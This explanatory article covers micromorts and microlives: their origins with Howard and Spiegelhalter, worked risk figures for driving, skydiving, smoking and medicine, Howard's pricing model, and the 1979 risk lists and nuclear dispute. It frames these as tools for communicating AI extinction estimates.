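# Micromorts and microlives as units for communicating AI extinction estimates

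## What do micromorts and microlives measure?

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death for one person, and a microlife is thirty minutes of adult life expectancy. Both units put different dangers on a common scale, so people can compare a motorcycle ride with an anaesthetic, or smoking with eating a burger every day. The decision analyst Ronald Howard suggested the micromort in the 1970s, and the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter explained the microlife to a wide readership in 2012.

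Several people who study artificial intelligence have published estimates of the probability that it will kill everyone. Few readers have any feel for a number like "5 per cent by 2100". Converting it into micromorts or microlives would let them compare it with the risks of driving or smoking. The two units count different things, and whether the comparison is fair depends partly on what they count.

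### The micromort

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 is 10 micromorts and a risk of 1 in 100 is 10,000. The unit turns small fractions into whole numbers that people can compare at a glance. In *Understanding uncertainty*, Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010) illustrate the size of one micromort with a form of Russian roulette in which the player throws twenty coins and dies only if they all land heads. This happens once in 2^20 throws, or about once in 1.05 million.

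In 2008, about 18,000 people in England and Wales died from external causes such as accidents, murder and suicide. Dividing that by the population of 54 million and by 365 days gives an average risk of about one micromort per person per day, which serves as a benchmark for everyday risk.

A number of micromorts means little without a unit of exposure, such as per mile, per operation or per day. The choice of unit is partly a matter of convenience. Spiegelhalter and Pearson rate leisure activities per episode rather than per hour because people decide whether to go on a dive, not whether to spend another hour diving. Extinction estimates have no natural episode. The only exposure is being alive during the period in question, so the estimate has to include the length of that period.

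*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025, or one per 91 million miles. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so it corresponds to 91 miles of driving. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year at the average rate takes on about 110 micromorts a year.

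The British figure is much lower. road.cc (2026), a cycling news site, reported the government's final count of 1,538 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* (2026) gives that year's traffic as 342.6 billion vehicle miles. Dividing deaths by miles gives 4.5 deaths per billion miles, or about 223 miles per micromort.

Part of the difference between published US and UK figures often comes from which deaths are counted. The American figure of 91 miles per micromort and the British figure of 223 both include pedestrians and cyclists. Counting only the 629 people who died inside cars in Britain, over the 262.4 billion miles that cars and taxis drove, gives about 417 miles per micromort. Comparing that figure with the American 91 would overstate the gap. When both counts include pedestrians and cyclists, the US still has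 about two and a half times as many deaths per mile driven as Britain.

The casualty statistics don't explain the rest, but they offer some clues. Risk depends heavily on the type of road. In 2024 British motorways carried 21 per cent of traffic but accounted for 6 per cent of road deaths, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). Rates also vary widely within the United States. NHTSA projects 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles for Massachusetts in 2025 and 1.59 for New Mexico, or 175 and 63 miles per micromort. A national average can therefore differ greatly from the risk on a particular journey. It also isn't quite a driver's own risk, since some of the dead were on foot and many cars carry more than one person.

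Skydiving has a clearer unit of exposure, the jump, but far fewer deaths to count. The United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?* lists 16 deaths in an estimated 3.47 million jumps in 2025, or 4.6 micromorts a jump. The year before, there were 9 deaths in 3.88 million jumps, or 2.3 micromorts a jump. With so few deaths, the yearly figure fluctuates by chance, so the sport is unlikely to have become twice as dangerous. Pooling the ten years from 2016 to 2025 gives 4.3 micromorts a jump.

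The figures for medicine are older. Spiegelhalter and Pearson quote a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for a general anaesthetic, which is 10 micromorts. This excludes the risk of the operation itself, which varies too much with the procedure and the patient's health for a single figure. A 1 per cent risk of death from an operation is 10,000 micromorts, a thousand times the risk from the anaesthetic. Being in hospital also carries some risk. English hospitals reported 3,735 deaths from safety lapses in the year to June 2009, about ten a day among some 135,000 inpatients, or at least 75 micromorts per day in hospital.

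The last comparison is with the risk of dying from any cause at all. Here age matters enormously. As Spiegelhalter (2016), in *How old are you, really?*, shows from English and Welsh data, the yearly chance of death rises by roughly 10 per cent with each year of age after 30, and so doubles about every seven years. Demographers know this pattern as Gompertz's law. It allows a rough calculation of the daily risk at any adult age from a single life expectancy. If h is the yearly risk at some age below about 40, and k is the rate at which the risk grows (about 0.09), then

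remaining years ≈ (ln(k/h) − ½) / k.

An English man of 35 had about 45 years left on the mortality rates of the time. Putting 45 into the formula gives a yearly risk of about 0.00095, or 2.6 micromorts a day. At k = 0.09, that risk grows 57-fold over the next 45 years, to about 150 micromorts a day at 80. The same calculation for a woman, who had 48 years left at 35, gives about 115 a day at 80. Running the formula backwards to 25 gives around one micromort a day for either sex. That value is less reliable, because young men have extra deaths between 15 and 25 that the law doesn't capture.

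| Exposure | Micromorts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles of driving, United States | 1.1 | All road deaths, 2025 |
| 100 miles of driving, Great Britain | 0.45 | All road deaths, 2025 |
| 100 miles by car, Great Britain | 0.24 | Deaths of car occupants only, 2025 |
| One skydive, United States | 4.6 | 16 deaths in 2025 |
| General anaesthetic, without the surgery | 10 | Risk quoted in 2010 |
| One day in an English hospital | at least 75 | Safety lapses only, 2008–09 |
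| One day of life at 25, all causes | about 1 | Calculated from Gompertz's law |
| One day of life at 80, all causes | about 115 (women) to 150 (men) | Calculated from Gompertz's law |

All of these are averages over large groups, and they go out of date. In 2010 Spiegelhalter and Pearson equated the risk of an anaesthetic with that of riding 60 miles on a motorcycle, which implies 6 miles per micromort. The British motorcycling rate for 2024, 115.2 deaths per billion miles, implies nearly 9 miles per micromort.

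### The microlife

A cigarette almost never kills the smoker on the day they smoke it, so its risk would be odd to quote in micromorts. Epidemiologists usually describe this sort of danger with a hazard ratio, which is the death rate among people with a habit divided by the death rate among similar people without it. Hazard ratios are awkward to explain to the public. One study found a ratio of 1.13 for eating an extra portion of red meat a day, which led a newspaper to claim that cutting down could avoid 10 per cent of all deaths.

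In *Using speed of ageing and “microlives”*, a BMJ article, Spiegelhalter (2012) converts the ratio into time. Multiplying a 35-year-old man's death rates by 1.13 for the rest of his life lowers his expected age at death from about 80 to 79. Spread over the 45 years he has left, the lost year comes to about half an hour a day. On average, it is as if each day's portion of meat took half an hour off his life, and this half hour is called a microlife.

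Smoking 20 cigarettes a day costs a man ten of them. The derivation has four steps.

1. Find the hazard ratio. Men who smoke 15 to 24 cigarettes a day die at 2.17 times the rate of comparable men who don't smoke.
2. Turn it into years of life. Multiply every death rate in the life table (the list of death rates at each age) by 2.17 from age 35 onwards, and work out life expectancy again. It falls by 7.7 years, from about 45 remaining years to about 37.3.
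3. Turn the years into half hours. A year contains about 17,500 of them, so the loss comes to roughly 135,000 microlives.
4. Divide by the days of smoking. A life of 37.3 more years has about 13,600 days, and 135,000 divided by 13,600 is 9.9.

In the last step, dividing the same loss by the 45 years a non-smoker could expect gives 8 microlives a day. The published figure of 10 requires dividing by the smoker's own, shorter life expectancy. For small effects, such as the burger, the two methods give nearly the same result.

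Ten microlives are five hours, so Spiegelhalter wants people to picture someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day as moving towards death at 29 hours a day instead of 24. The loss works out at 15 minutes per cigarette. Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Understanding uncertainty*, checks this figure against a different kind of evidence, a fifty-year study of 40,000 British doctors, many of whom gave up smoking during it. A man who stopped at 40 gained about nine years of life. Had he carried on, he would have smoked some 325,000 cigarettes in his remaining thirty years, and nine years divided by 325,000 is again about 15 minutes. A cruder estimate, which compared smokers with non-smokers, had produced 11 minutes.

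Under Gompertz's law, the risk of death grows by a fixed percentage with each year of age, so multiplying the risk by some factor has the same effect as making the person older by a fixed number of years. For a hazard ratio r, the shift is ln(r)/k, or roughly 11 × ln(r) years, where k is the exponential growth rate of the risk per year of age. A ratio of 2.17 gives about 8.5 years, slightly more than the 7.7 from the life table. For ratios between 0.75 and 1.3, Spiegelhalter fits a similar rule directly to the daily loss, which is 10.9 × ln(r) microlives for men and 9.3 × ln(r) for women. As a rule of thumb, each extra 10 per cent on the death rate takes away about one microlife a day.

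The method works for gains as well as losses. Watching two hours of television a day takes away about one microlife, as does being 5 kg overweight. A daily statin adds one, the first 20 minutes of exercise add two, and a diet with plenty of fruit and vegetables adds about four. The method also applies to fixed characteristics such as sex, with men losing four microlives a day compared with women.

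These figures are much less certain than the road statistics. They come from comparing groups of people who differ in more than the habit in question, and no statistical adjustment removes that problem entirely. Studies of diet are especially open to dispute. The method assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same for a whole lifetime, and the starting age of 35 is arbitrary, although moving it by ten years changes the results by only about a fifth. The method also can't measure the effect of a single cigarette. Fifteen minutes is the average loss per cigarette over a lifelong habit in a large population, and nobody knows what two cigarettes do to someone who then stops. The microlife also ignores the quality of the time lost, so a half hour in a nursing home counts the same as any other.

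### From one unit to the other

A chance of death shortens life expectancy in proportion. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk of dying today gives up, on average, a millionth of the time they have left. So

microlives lost = micromorts × (half hours of life remaining ÷ 1,000,000).

A million half hours is 57 years. When Spiegelhalter wrote, a British man of 22 or a woman of 26 could expect to live about that much longer, so one micromort reduced their life expectancy by almost exactly one microlife. The two units have parallel names because of this match, but it holds only around that age. A child with 80 years ahead loses 1.4 microlives from the same risk, and a man of 35 with 45 years left loses 0.79. A man of 80, who has about nine years left according to the mortality figures above, loses 0.16 of a microlife, or just under five minutes.

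Micromorts therefore count every death equally, while microlives weigh each death by the years of life it takes away. The same skydive carries as many micromorts for a student as for an 80-year-old, but about six times as many microlives. Neither choice of unit is a mistake, but a writer who picks one takes a position on whether an old person's death should count for less. Likewise, a given probability of extinction from AI this year is the same number of micromorts for everyone alive, but the number of microlives is highest for children.

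Micromorts also suit acute risks, while microlives suit chronic ones. A motorcycle ride is an acute risk because it may kill the rider, but a rider who gets home safely is no closer to death than before. Smoking is a chronic risk because its damage builds up in the body. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare the two with lottery tickets. An acute risk is a ticket for today's draw only, and whoever doesn't "win" can throw it away. A smoker has to keep every ticket, and each day's draw includes all of them. For this reason Spiegelhalter thinks acute risks are not well expressed as changes in life expectancy, even though the formula allows it. When people are exposed to one micromort, about one in a million loses all their remaining life and the others lose nothing, so nobody actually loses 30 minutes.

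Acute risks add up over repeated exposures, so the more often a person rides a motorcycle, the more likely they are to die on one eventually. Simple addition is accurate enough while the total is small. One micromort a day for a year comes to about 365 micromorts. With large totals, addition overstates the risk because a person can only die once. A million separate exposures of one micromort each give a 63 per cent chance of death, whereas addition would give 100 per cent. This rarely matters for driving or skydiving, but an extinction estimate of 10 per cent is 100,000 micromorts, and at that size how one divides it into years or days begins to affect the answer.

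A sudden AI catastrophe would be an acute risk. If a year passes without one, the risk, however large, leaves no bodily damage. The micromort is therefore the more natural unit, and converting to microlives requires multiplying the risk by each person's remaining life expectancy.

### What p(doom) means

People who discuss the dangers of AI often give their "p(doom)", meaning their own probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The term is informal and has no agreed definition or time span. One person may mean that everyone is dead by 2100, while another means any existential catastrophe at any future date. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which need not kill everyone. If AI systems took permanent control of the world, for instance, billions of people might still live to old age. This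 affects the conversion because micromorts measure only the risk of death. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 10 per cent, and they think that everyone dies in half of those outcomes and people live out their normal spans in the other half. Reading the 10 per cent as a chance of death gives 100,000 micromorts per person, twice the 50,000 that their beliefs imply.

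## What problem was the micromort invented to solve?

Ronald Howard introduced the micromort to help people put a price on small risks to their own lives. People trade money against a chance of death whenever they pay extra for a safer car or take a riskier job for higher wages. Howard wanted each person to make these trades consistently. For example, someone who pays $500 to avoid a small risk at home shouldn't accept the same risk at work for $50.

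Howard, who taught at Stanford University, gave the field of decision analysis its name, as Matheson and three other colleagues recall in a memorial (*Engineering Good Decisions*, 2026). He presented his model of hazardous choices at a General Motors symposium in October 1979, and Schwing and Albers published the symposium papers in *Societal Risk Assessment* (1980). His paper, "On Making Life and Death Decisions", also appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

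### How analysts valued lives before Howard

At the time, analysts who weighed safety spending against deaths often valued a life at the income the person could still expect to earn, with distant years counting for less. *The Value of Human Life* (Linnerooth, 1979) describes this method as popular despite an old criticism that it measures society's lost output and leaves out the person's own wish to live. Taken literally, the method gives a retired person's life no value.

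The economist Thomas Schelling objected in 1968 that a man's future earnings need not be related to what he would pay to reduce his risk of death. Some economists therefore tried to measure that payment directly. If each of 1,000 people would pay $200 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, together they would pay $200,000 and save one life on average. Linnerooth warns that this total is not what any one of them would pay to escape certain death.

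Meanwhile, government agencies were putting very different prices on a life, often without stating them. A 1978 paper by Daniel Owen, James Matheson and Howard, also in Howard and Matheson's collection, compares several. Highway planners valued a life at $140,000, while proposed rules for radioactive waste from reactors implied $5 million. Moving money from reactor waste to roads would therefore save more lives at no extra cost.

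The same paper shows how an "acceptable" probability can imply an unstated dollar value for a life. Suppose a major reactor accident would kill 1,000 people and do $10 billion of damage. Across 100 reactors, a safer design cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, but adds $100 million to the building cost. Spread over forty years at 8 per cent interest, that is $8.39 million a year. The safer design prevents 0.009 expected deaths and about $90,000 of expected damage a year. Anyone who chooses it on these grounds implicitly values a life at more than $920 million.

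### The black pill

Howard approached the question from the point of view of the person at risk. He imagined someone being offered x dollars to swallow a black pill that had probability p of killing them instantly and painlessly, and asked how large x must be for them to accept.

The probability in this story is the person's own estimate. Matheson and his colleagues recall that Howard regarded every probability as a description of what someone knows, not as a physical property of the coin or the pill. His model therefore works with any credence (a probability that expresses a degree of belief) and doesn't require a count of past deaths.

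To find the payment, Howard needs four facts about the person.

1. How much do they expect to consume? Howard replaces their uncertain future with a constant yearly amount c, over and above what they need to survive.
2. How do they trade length of life against comfort? Howard scores a life of ℓ years as w = c × (ℓ/L)^η, where L is their life expectancy. With η = 2, a life 1 per cent shorter needs about 2 per cent more consumption to be equally good.
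3. How do they feel about gambles? Howard uses the utility function u = −exp(−w/ρ), in which ρ is the person's risk tolerance. A larger ρ means they mind gambles less.
4. What could they do with the money? Howard assumes that they use the x dollars to buy an annuity, a fixed yearly income for the rest of their life.

Let A be the average value of exp(−w/ρ) over all the lengths of life the person might have, at their present consumption. Let B be the same average once the payment has raised their consumption. Lower values are better, and immediate death scores 1, because w is then zero. Refusing the pill gives A. Taking it gives B with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p. The person is indifferent when the two are equal:

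A = (1 − p)B + p, and therefore p = (A − B)/(1 − B).

A larger payment makes B smaller, but B can't fall below zero, so p can't rise above A. A is therefore the largest risk of death the person would accept for any amount of money. The limit exists because extra money improves their life by less and less, and they can enjoy it only if they survive.

Howard's example is a 25-year-old American man who can expect to live another 46.2 years and consumes $20,000 a year. Interest rates are 5 per cent and η is 2. His risk tolerance is $6,000, which means he is roughly indifferent between his present $20,000 and an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life. For this man A is 0.103, which is less than the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette, so he would refuse to play at any price.

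For small risks, the payment he demands is simply proportional to the risk. Howard calls the ratio of payment to risk the small-risk life value. As the risk shrinks towards zero, the formula gives

small-risk life value = ρ(1 − A)/(aD),

where a is the yearly income that one dollar buys as an annuity, and D is the average of (ℓ/L)^η × exp(−w/ρ). It comes to $2.43 million, or $2.43 per micromort. The man would want $243 to take a pill with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing him.

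The $2.43 price depends on the inputs and shouldn't be taken as the price for people in general. It rises in proportion to consumption, provided that risk tolerance rises with it, so the same man on $10,000 a year would value a micromort at about $1.22. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the price drops to $1.42, because a dollar then buys a larger annuity and he needs fewer dollars. A man of 35 with the same preferences has a price of $2.16. Howard told the symposium that when he set the exercise for his classes, some people valued a whole life at $1 million and others at $50 million.

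### The white pill

More often, people pay to get rid of a risk they already face. In his second thought experiment, Howard imagines someone about to have an operation that will kill them with probability p, and asks how much they would pay for a white pill that would remove the danger.

Let C be the average of exp(−w/ρ) after the person has given up x dollars, which they finance by consuming less each year. Buying the pill gives C, and refusing it gives A with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p. So

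C = (1 − p)A + p, and therefore p = (C − A)/(1 − A).

To avoid otherwise certain death, a person will pay everything they have beyond what they need for bare survival. For the man in the example, this is $363,000, which Howard calls his economic life value. His small-risk life value is 6.7 times as large. On this model, analysts who used figures like the $363,000 to decide on safety measures were spending far less than the people at risk would have wanted.

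For small risks, the man would pay the same price for the white pill as he would demand for taking the black one, $2.43 per micromort. For certain death the two prices are completely different, since no sum would buy his life but he can't pay more than $363,000 to save it. People had long been puzzled that someone could refuse to sell their life at any price and still run small risks for modest pay. Linnerooth had noticed the same difference between risking a life and saving one. In Howard's model, a perfectly consistent person can behave in both ways.

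Howard then used the price to calculate what the man would pay to eliminate specific risks. American accident statistics for 1966 gave an average risk of 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles and 100 from falls. At $2.43 per micromort, the man would pay $243 a year to eliminate the risk from falls and $656 to eliminate the risk from motor vehicles, so spending $1,000 a year to avoid all motor accidents would be a mistake for him.

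An audience member pointed out that about 90 per cent of people who die from falls are 65 or older, so a young man should use a lower figure. Howard agreed and said the statistics were only a starting point. Each person should adjust them to fit their own case, while remembering that most people think they drive better than everyone else.

The model also covers dangers that last for years. Adding 250 micromorts to every remaining year of the man's life would shorten it by 0.3 years on average, and he would want $13,000 now, or $700 a year, to accept this. Doubling his risk of death in every year, which Howard compares to heavy smoking, would shorten his life expectancy by 7.8 years, close to the 7.7 years that Spiegelhalter later calculated for smokers. The man would want $212,000, or $12,400 a year, to accept that risk.

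### Where the price stops working

Howard named the micromort partly to discourage people from applying the price per micromort to large risks, for example by multiplying it by a million and treating the result as the price of a life. He regards the price as valid up to about 1,000 micromorts, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Most dangers from products and jobs fall below this in a year. Some medical decisions don't, and for those he recommends the full model.

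Putting Howard's life table through the two formulas shows how quickly the price fails beyond that point.

| Risk of death | Cost at $2.43 per micromort | Payment he would demand to accept it | Payment he would make to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 micromorts (0.1%) | $2,430 | about $2,450 | about $2,410 |
| 10,000 micromorts (1%) | $24,300 | about $26,500 | about $22,500 |
| 50,000 micromorts (5%) | $121,500 | about $220,000 | about $89,000 |
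| 103,000 micromorts (10.3%) | $250,000 | no sum is enough | about $145,000 |
| 1,000,000 micromorts (certain death) | $2.43 million | no sum is enough | $363,000 |

At 1,000 micromorts the fixed price is off by less than 1 per cent, and even at 10,000 it is a tolerable approximation. At 50,000 micromorts the man would demand nearly twice the amount calculated from the fixed price to accept the risk, but would pay only about three quarters of that amount to remove it. An extinction estimate of 10 per cent, taken as a single risk, is 100,000 micromorts, a hundred times Howard's limit.

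The level of risk that no payment could persuade someone to accept depends on the model's assumptions. Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, object to the annuity in Howard's model because it makes people consume the same amount every year. In their model, people save, borrow and change their spending as their prospects change. For a 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year and faces an extra risk of death in ten years' time, the price is $6.435 per micromort. He would accept 1,000 micromorts for $6,494 or pay $6,381 to avoid them, so a single price per micromort still works well for a risk of that size. For a 1 per cent risk, the two amounts are $71,001 and $59,498, and no payment would persuade him to accept a risk above 5.7 per cent.

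The two models agree on the range in which the price is safe to use but disagree on the largest acceptable risk, which is 10.3 per cent in one and 5.7 per cent in the other. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same exponential form for people's attitude to gambles. But in any model where money has diminishing returns and is worthless to the dead, large risks cost proportionally more than small ones. Howard's figure of a thousand is a sensible rule of thumb for where this starts to matter.

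### Risks imposed on other people

A person can use the model to decide what risks to take. Much of Howard's paper is about the ethical question of whether anyone else may decide for them. His principle is that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without that person's consent. Someone who fires a gun in random directions violates it even if they don't want to hurt anyone. Howard admits that everybody endangers everybody else to some small degree, so the law can't forbid all imposed risk and has to set a limit instead.

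Howard proposed letting courts measure the imposed risk in money. A court would first determine the probability of death from past records, experiments and expert opinion. It would then establish the small-risk life value of the person at risk, checking their claims against their behaviour. A circus performer who takes large risks for pay couldn't plausibly claim that no amount of money would compensate them for a much smaller risk. The court would multiply the probability by the life value to get what Howard calls the risk evaluation, and the remedy would depend on its size.

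- Below about 10 cents, or one 100,000th of average annual income, the risk is trifling and the law ignores it.
- Between 10 cents and $10, the activity may go ahead if whoever imposes the risk buys insurance. If the person dies as a result, the insurer pays their full small-risk life value.
- Above about $10, or a thousandth of average annual income, the risk is serious and a court can forbid it. To continue, whoever imposes it must make the activity safer or buy the person's consent, at whatever price that person asks.

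At $2.43 per micromort, the two boundaries are about 0.04 and 4 micromorts. The upper one is roughly the risk of driving 370 miles at the American death rate for 2025. Howard doesn't say over what period to count the risk, and the choice of period matters a lot for an activity that goes on for decades.

The insurance rule encourages people to ask for consent even when the law doesn't require it. An insurer who must pay out $2.43 million with probability p will charge at least $2.43 million × p, which is the sum the man would have accepted to take the risk. Paying him directly therefore costs whoever imposes the risk no more than buying insurance. If no company will insure a project in the middle range, the project can't proceed.

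Large installations such as airports and nuclear power plants put many people at risk, and any one of them might refuse to sell the right to impose that risk. Howard rules out government compulsion and suggests instead that builders buy options in several areas. A builder might pay each resident $10 for the option to impose 100 micromorts a year, then $100 a year if the plant goes ahead. If someone in one area refuses, the builder goes elsewhere. Howard also wants shareholders to be personally liable when their company causes the deaths of outsiders, who, unlike its creditors, never agreed to limited liability.

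Under the legal scheme, the same danger could be legal beside one house and illegal beside the next, because people's life values differ. With the values Howard found in his classes, a neighbour whose life value is $1 million could stop only risks above 10 micromorts, while one whose life value is $50 million could stop risks above 0.2 micromorts. Life value rises with consumption, so richer people would generally get more protection.

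Sauer (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, written in Howard's department at Stanford, proposes limits that are the same for everyone and depend on objective events, not on anyone's values, age or health. He considers a lifetime chance of serious injury of 1 in 1,000 unacceptable, 1 in 100,000 trivial, and 1 in 10,000 a grey area. A risk of one in a million a year falls in the grey area, since it adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over seventy years. At that level he wants the two sides to compromise. A court could stop an activity with ten times that risk, and there would be no remedy for one with a tenth of it. For a risk of death, these limits are 10 and 0.1 micromorts a year, not far from the boundaries Howard's rule gives for his own example.

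Sauer's limits are easier to apply because a court doesn't have to find out how much people value their own lives. But using them gives up part of what Howard wanted, which was for each person to decide how much a risk mattered. He disliked the idea of officials deciding for them. When someone at the symposium asked how to combine the values of a group with different ages and incomes for a public policy, he replied that this was what he would not do. A county health commissioner objected that she had to make such decisions all the time, for example when she asked taxpayers to pay for removing a chemical from wells. Howard still said he hoped nobody would use his method for public policy.

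### Disability and medicine

*On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) extends the model to injuries that people survive. Howard asks what fraction of their remaining years, in the health they expect, a person would consider as good as all those years with a given disability. If the answer for blindness is 0.3, each blind year counts as 0.3 of a healthy one. For the man in the example, a one-in-a-million chance of a disability at that level costs $1.70, compared with $2.43 for a micromort.

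Small risks of different injuries can then be added. Suppose an activity carries a 50-in-a-million chance of death, a 250-in-a-million chance of losing a leg and a 700-in-a-million chance of losing a finger. If the man rates life without the leg at 0.3 and without the finger at 0.9, the three risks cost about $122, $424 and $61. He should want $606 to take part, most of it for the risk to his leg.

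For large risks, the 1984 paper returns to the full model. If the man had a disability that he rated at 0.5, he would accept up to a 38 per cent chance of dying in a free operation that could cure him. A healthy person would never accept that risk for money, but a badly disabled person would lose less by dying and could gain a cure.

The micromort was meant to prevent what Howard calls the incremental fallacy, the belief that if someone accepts a small extra risk for money, one can work out a sum for which they should agree to be killed. He admits that switching from "value of life" to dollars per micromort is only a cosmetic change, but implies that cosmetic changes can matter.

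Five years later, Howard (1989) turned to medical decisions. *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* defines a microprobability as a one-in-a-million chance of any event, and a micromort as a microprobability of death. The paper works through the case of a woman who faces an X-ray of the arteries in her head because her doctors suspect malformed blood vessels. It includes curves that patients can use to find an approximate price for such risks, given their sex, age and economic situation.

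But the abstract also suggests a simpler way to put a medical risk in perspective. People face about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles, so a patient can compare the examination with the danger of traffic without putting a price on either. Howard had taken the same figure of 270 from the 1966 statistics for his shopping list.

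## How did the units pass from decision analysis to public communication?

Howard wanted people to use micromorts to price their own risks, but most people who have heard of the unit know it from charts that rank dangers without pricing them. Such charts have a separate history, and two widely copied ones appeared in 1979, the year Howard presented his model at General Motors.

### The lists of 1979

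Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, published "Analyzing the Daily Risks of Life" in the magazine *Technology Review*. The article lists activities that each add one in a million to a person's chance of dying within the year, so each entry is one micromort in Howard's terms. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, reprinted the list in a 1988 manual for plant managers.

| Activity | Cause of death |
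|---|---|
| Smoking 1.4 cigarettes | Cancer, heart disease |
| Spending an hour in a coal mine | Black lung disease |
| Travelling six minutes by canoe | Accident |
| Travelling 300 miles by car | Accident |
| Living two months in Denver | Cancer from cosmic radiation |
| Eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter | Liver cancer from a mould toxin |
| Living five years at the boundary of a nuclear plant | Cancer from radiation |
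| Living 50 years within five miles of a nuclear plant | Cancer from radiation |

Wilson's list mixes counted deaths with calculated ones. Officials can count the miners killed in accidents, but nobody can identify the people killed by peanut butter, so that entry depends on a theory of how small doses cause cancer. Cars were probably several times more dangerous than the list suggests, even though road deaths can be counted. The list gives 300 miles of car travel per micromort, but another table in the manual gives 240 road deaths a year per million Americans. At the list's rate, the average American would have had to travel 72,000 miles a year by road to run that risk.

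People introduced further errors when copying the list. The Independent reported that a visiting professor at Stanford had used it to show how small a one-in-a-million risk is. The newspaper's version lists ten minutes on a bicycle as carrying that risk, but the manual lists ten miles.

The second list was *Catalog of risks* (Cohen and Lee, 1979), in which the physicist Bernard Cohen and his colleague I-Sing Lee converted accidents, diseases, jobs, marital status and military service in Vietnam into lost life expectancy. The loss was 2,250 days for a man who smoked, 1,100 for coal mining, 207 for motor accidents and 6 for coffee. The microlife measures the same kind of loss, but Cohen and Lee gave a lifetime total, while Spiegelhalter would later give a daily rate.

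For reactor accidents they gave two figures, both assuming that all American electricity was nuclear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the loss of life expectancy at 0.02 days, which is 29 minutes, or about one microlife over a lifetime. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of nuclear power, put it at two days, which is a hundred times the NRC's figure but a third of the loss from coffee.

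### The dispute over nuclear power

The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that both lists had a political purpose. Wilson thought his comparisons were most important for improving national decisions about health and accidents. Cohen and Lee wanted their ranking to serve, roughly, as "society's order of priorities", and complained that radiation received a great deal of attention despite ranking near the bottom. They argued that a society which tolerates cars and coffee has no good reason to spend so much effort on reactors. They wanted a whole country to be consistent about risk, as Howard had asked individuals to be about their own risks.

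The regulator had already reasoned in a similar way. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability and consequences of serious accidents. In its press release, the NRC compared nuclear power with other dangers and concluded that its risk was "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks". Critics attacked the study and the way its authors had handled comments on the draft, and the commission appointed a review group. In September 1978 the group reported that it was certain the study understated its margins of error, but couldn't say by how much.

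In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and told its staff to send out the study only with the review and a statement of the new policy. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast the following week, told viewers that the government had admitted some of its reassurance was unfounded. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

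Slovic and colleagues had several objections to the lists, the most basic being that a comparison doesn't tell anyone what to do. According to an earlier catalogue, an hour on a motorcycle is as risky as an hour of being 75, but that doesn't settle whether to ride one. Slovic and colleagues also doubted that averages help everybody. Some people find it enlightening that one take-off or landing shortens life expectancy by 15 minutes, but others are baffled, since a passenger either lands safely or loses far more than 15 minutes.

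They also complained that a single number omits things people care about, such as whether a danger is voluntary, whether they can control it, whether it could kill many at once, whether it threatens future generations, and whether those who bear the risk also get the benefits. Opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. A figure of 0.02 days averages such a disaster over everyone and every year, and does not show how bad it would be. Human extinction would also score badly on nearly all of these points, so the objection is at least as strong against a personal figure for AI risk.

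The nuclear figures were also much less certain than those for cars. There were too few accidents to count, so analysts had to model how a reactor could fail. John Holdren, a physicist and critic of the industry, argued that the chance of a serious mistake in such an analysis was large enough to make the tiny calculated probabilities meaningless. Suppose the calculated rate is one accident in a million years, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis missed something and the true rate is one in a hundred years. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the expected rate, ten times the calculated figure. The argument is weaker against an extinction estimate of several per cent, because a small chance of error can't raise it tenfold.

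Slovic and colleagues thought that vivid images of disaster can exaggerate the public's fear of reactors, but that experts can also fail to imagine how a system might break. They expected the two sides to disagree for a long time, and supporters of nuclear power kept using the method. *How To Rank Risks*, from the American Council on Science and Health, gives 0.04 days for all radioactive releases from nuclear power, including accidents, and 25 days for radon in homes.

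### Which comparisons do people accept?

The chemical industry also wanted to use such tables, and in 1988 its trade association commissioned the manual that reprinted Wilson's list. According to Peter Sandman, one of the manual's three authors, the association wanted the tables most, and he and his colleagues wrote the rest of the manual to soften them. Nearly every table carries a warning that using it for comparisons "can damage your credibility".

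The advice is in Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how likely the public is to find them relevant and not manipulative.

| Rank | What the speaker compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two dates, with an official standard, or with another estimate of it | The company's estimate beside the government's and an environmental group's |
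| 2 | Acting with not acting, two solutions to one problem, or the same risk in two places | Burning waste or burying it |
| 3 | Average risk with peak risk, or one source of a harm with all sources | The plant's share of local lung cancer |
| 4 | Risk with cost or benefit, or with another specific cause of the same disease | Lung cancer from the plant and from natural radon |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | The plant's emissions and the drive to the meeting |

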